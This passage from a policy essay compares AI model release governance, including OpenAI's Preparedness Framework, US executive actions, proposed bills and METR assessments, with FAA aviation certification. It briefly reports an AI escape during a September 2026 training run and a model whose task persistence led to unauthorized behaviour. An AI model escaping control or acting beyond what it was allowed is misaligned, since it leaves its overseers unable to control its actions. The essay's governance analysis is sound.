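The company grants this permission to itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By contrast, an airline needs the FAA's approval for Category III landings. The FAA can also withdraw permission to fly, as it did when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash.

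Some binding rules exist. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice among the legal requirements its governance framework addresses. Neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

A June 2026 US executive order created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request.

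The government can therefore stop a release, but developers and the public do not know what evidence would satisfy it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. An airline, by contrast, can read in a public document that 90 of its first 100 landings must succeed. Published criteria let a developer plan its tests and let outsiders judge whether officials are too strict or too lenient.

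Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December:

- The MONITOR Act comes closest to aviation, because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for about nine new models at the recent rate.
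- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Not everyone in the industry opposes regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

Companies are admitting outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements covering METR and three other organizations, which let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than those for the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, although it removed nothing.

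Assessors can publish their findings, within limits. In its November study of AI research at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. But no assessor can refuse permission, as an FAA inspector can after watching a poor landing. A regulator's power also doesn't help much without detailed knowledge. The FAA had full authority over MCAS but did not understand it. No organization yet combines the knowledge that assessors have, which is partial, with the government's limited power.

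### OpenAI's pauses

Without an outside authority, much depends on whether developers will hold back voluntarily. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It did not restart the run in which the escape happened, even though the training already penalized such behaviour.

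OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behaviour. By December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale.

No law required these decisions, and they involved a sacrifice, so they are evidence that a developer can stop. But both training pauses followed failures that OpenAI already knew about, and each lasted two weeks or less. ChatGPT and the company's other public products kept running during the pauses. OpenAI itself decided when to resume, after promising to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Airlines, by contrast, had to wait at least six months before moving from some visibility limits to the next, even when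 nothing had gone wrong.

Competitors did not all pause at the same time either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. According to 北京商报, Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its own incidents, and it paused non-essential training.

OpenAI now argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan for developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The plan would bring back the aviation method's fixed stages, but it does not yet specify the first threshold or what a developer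 would have to show to pass it.
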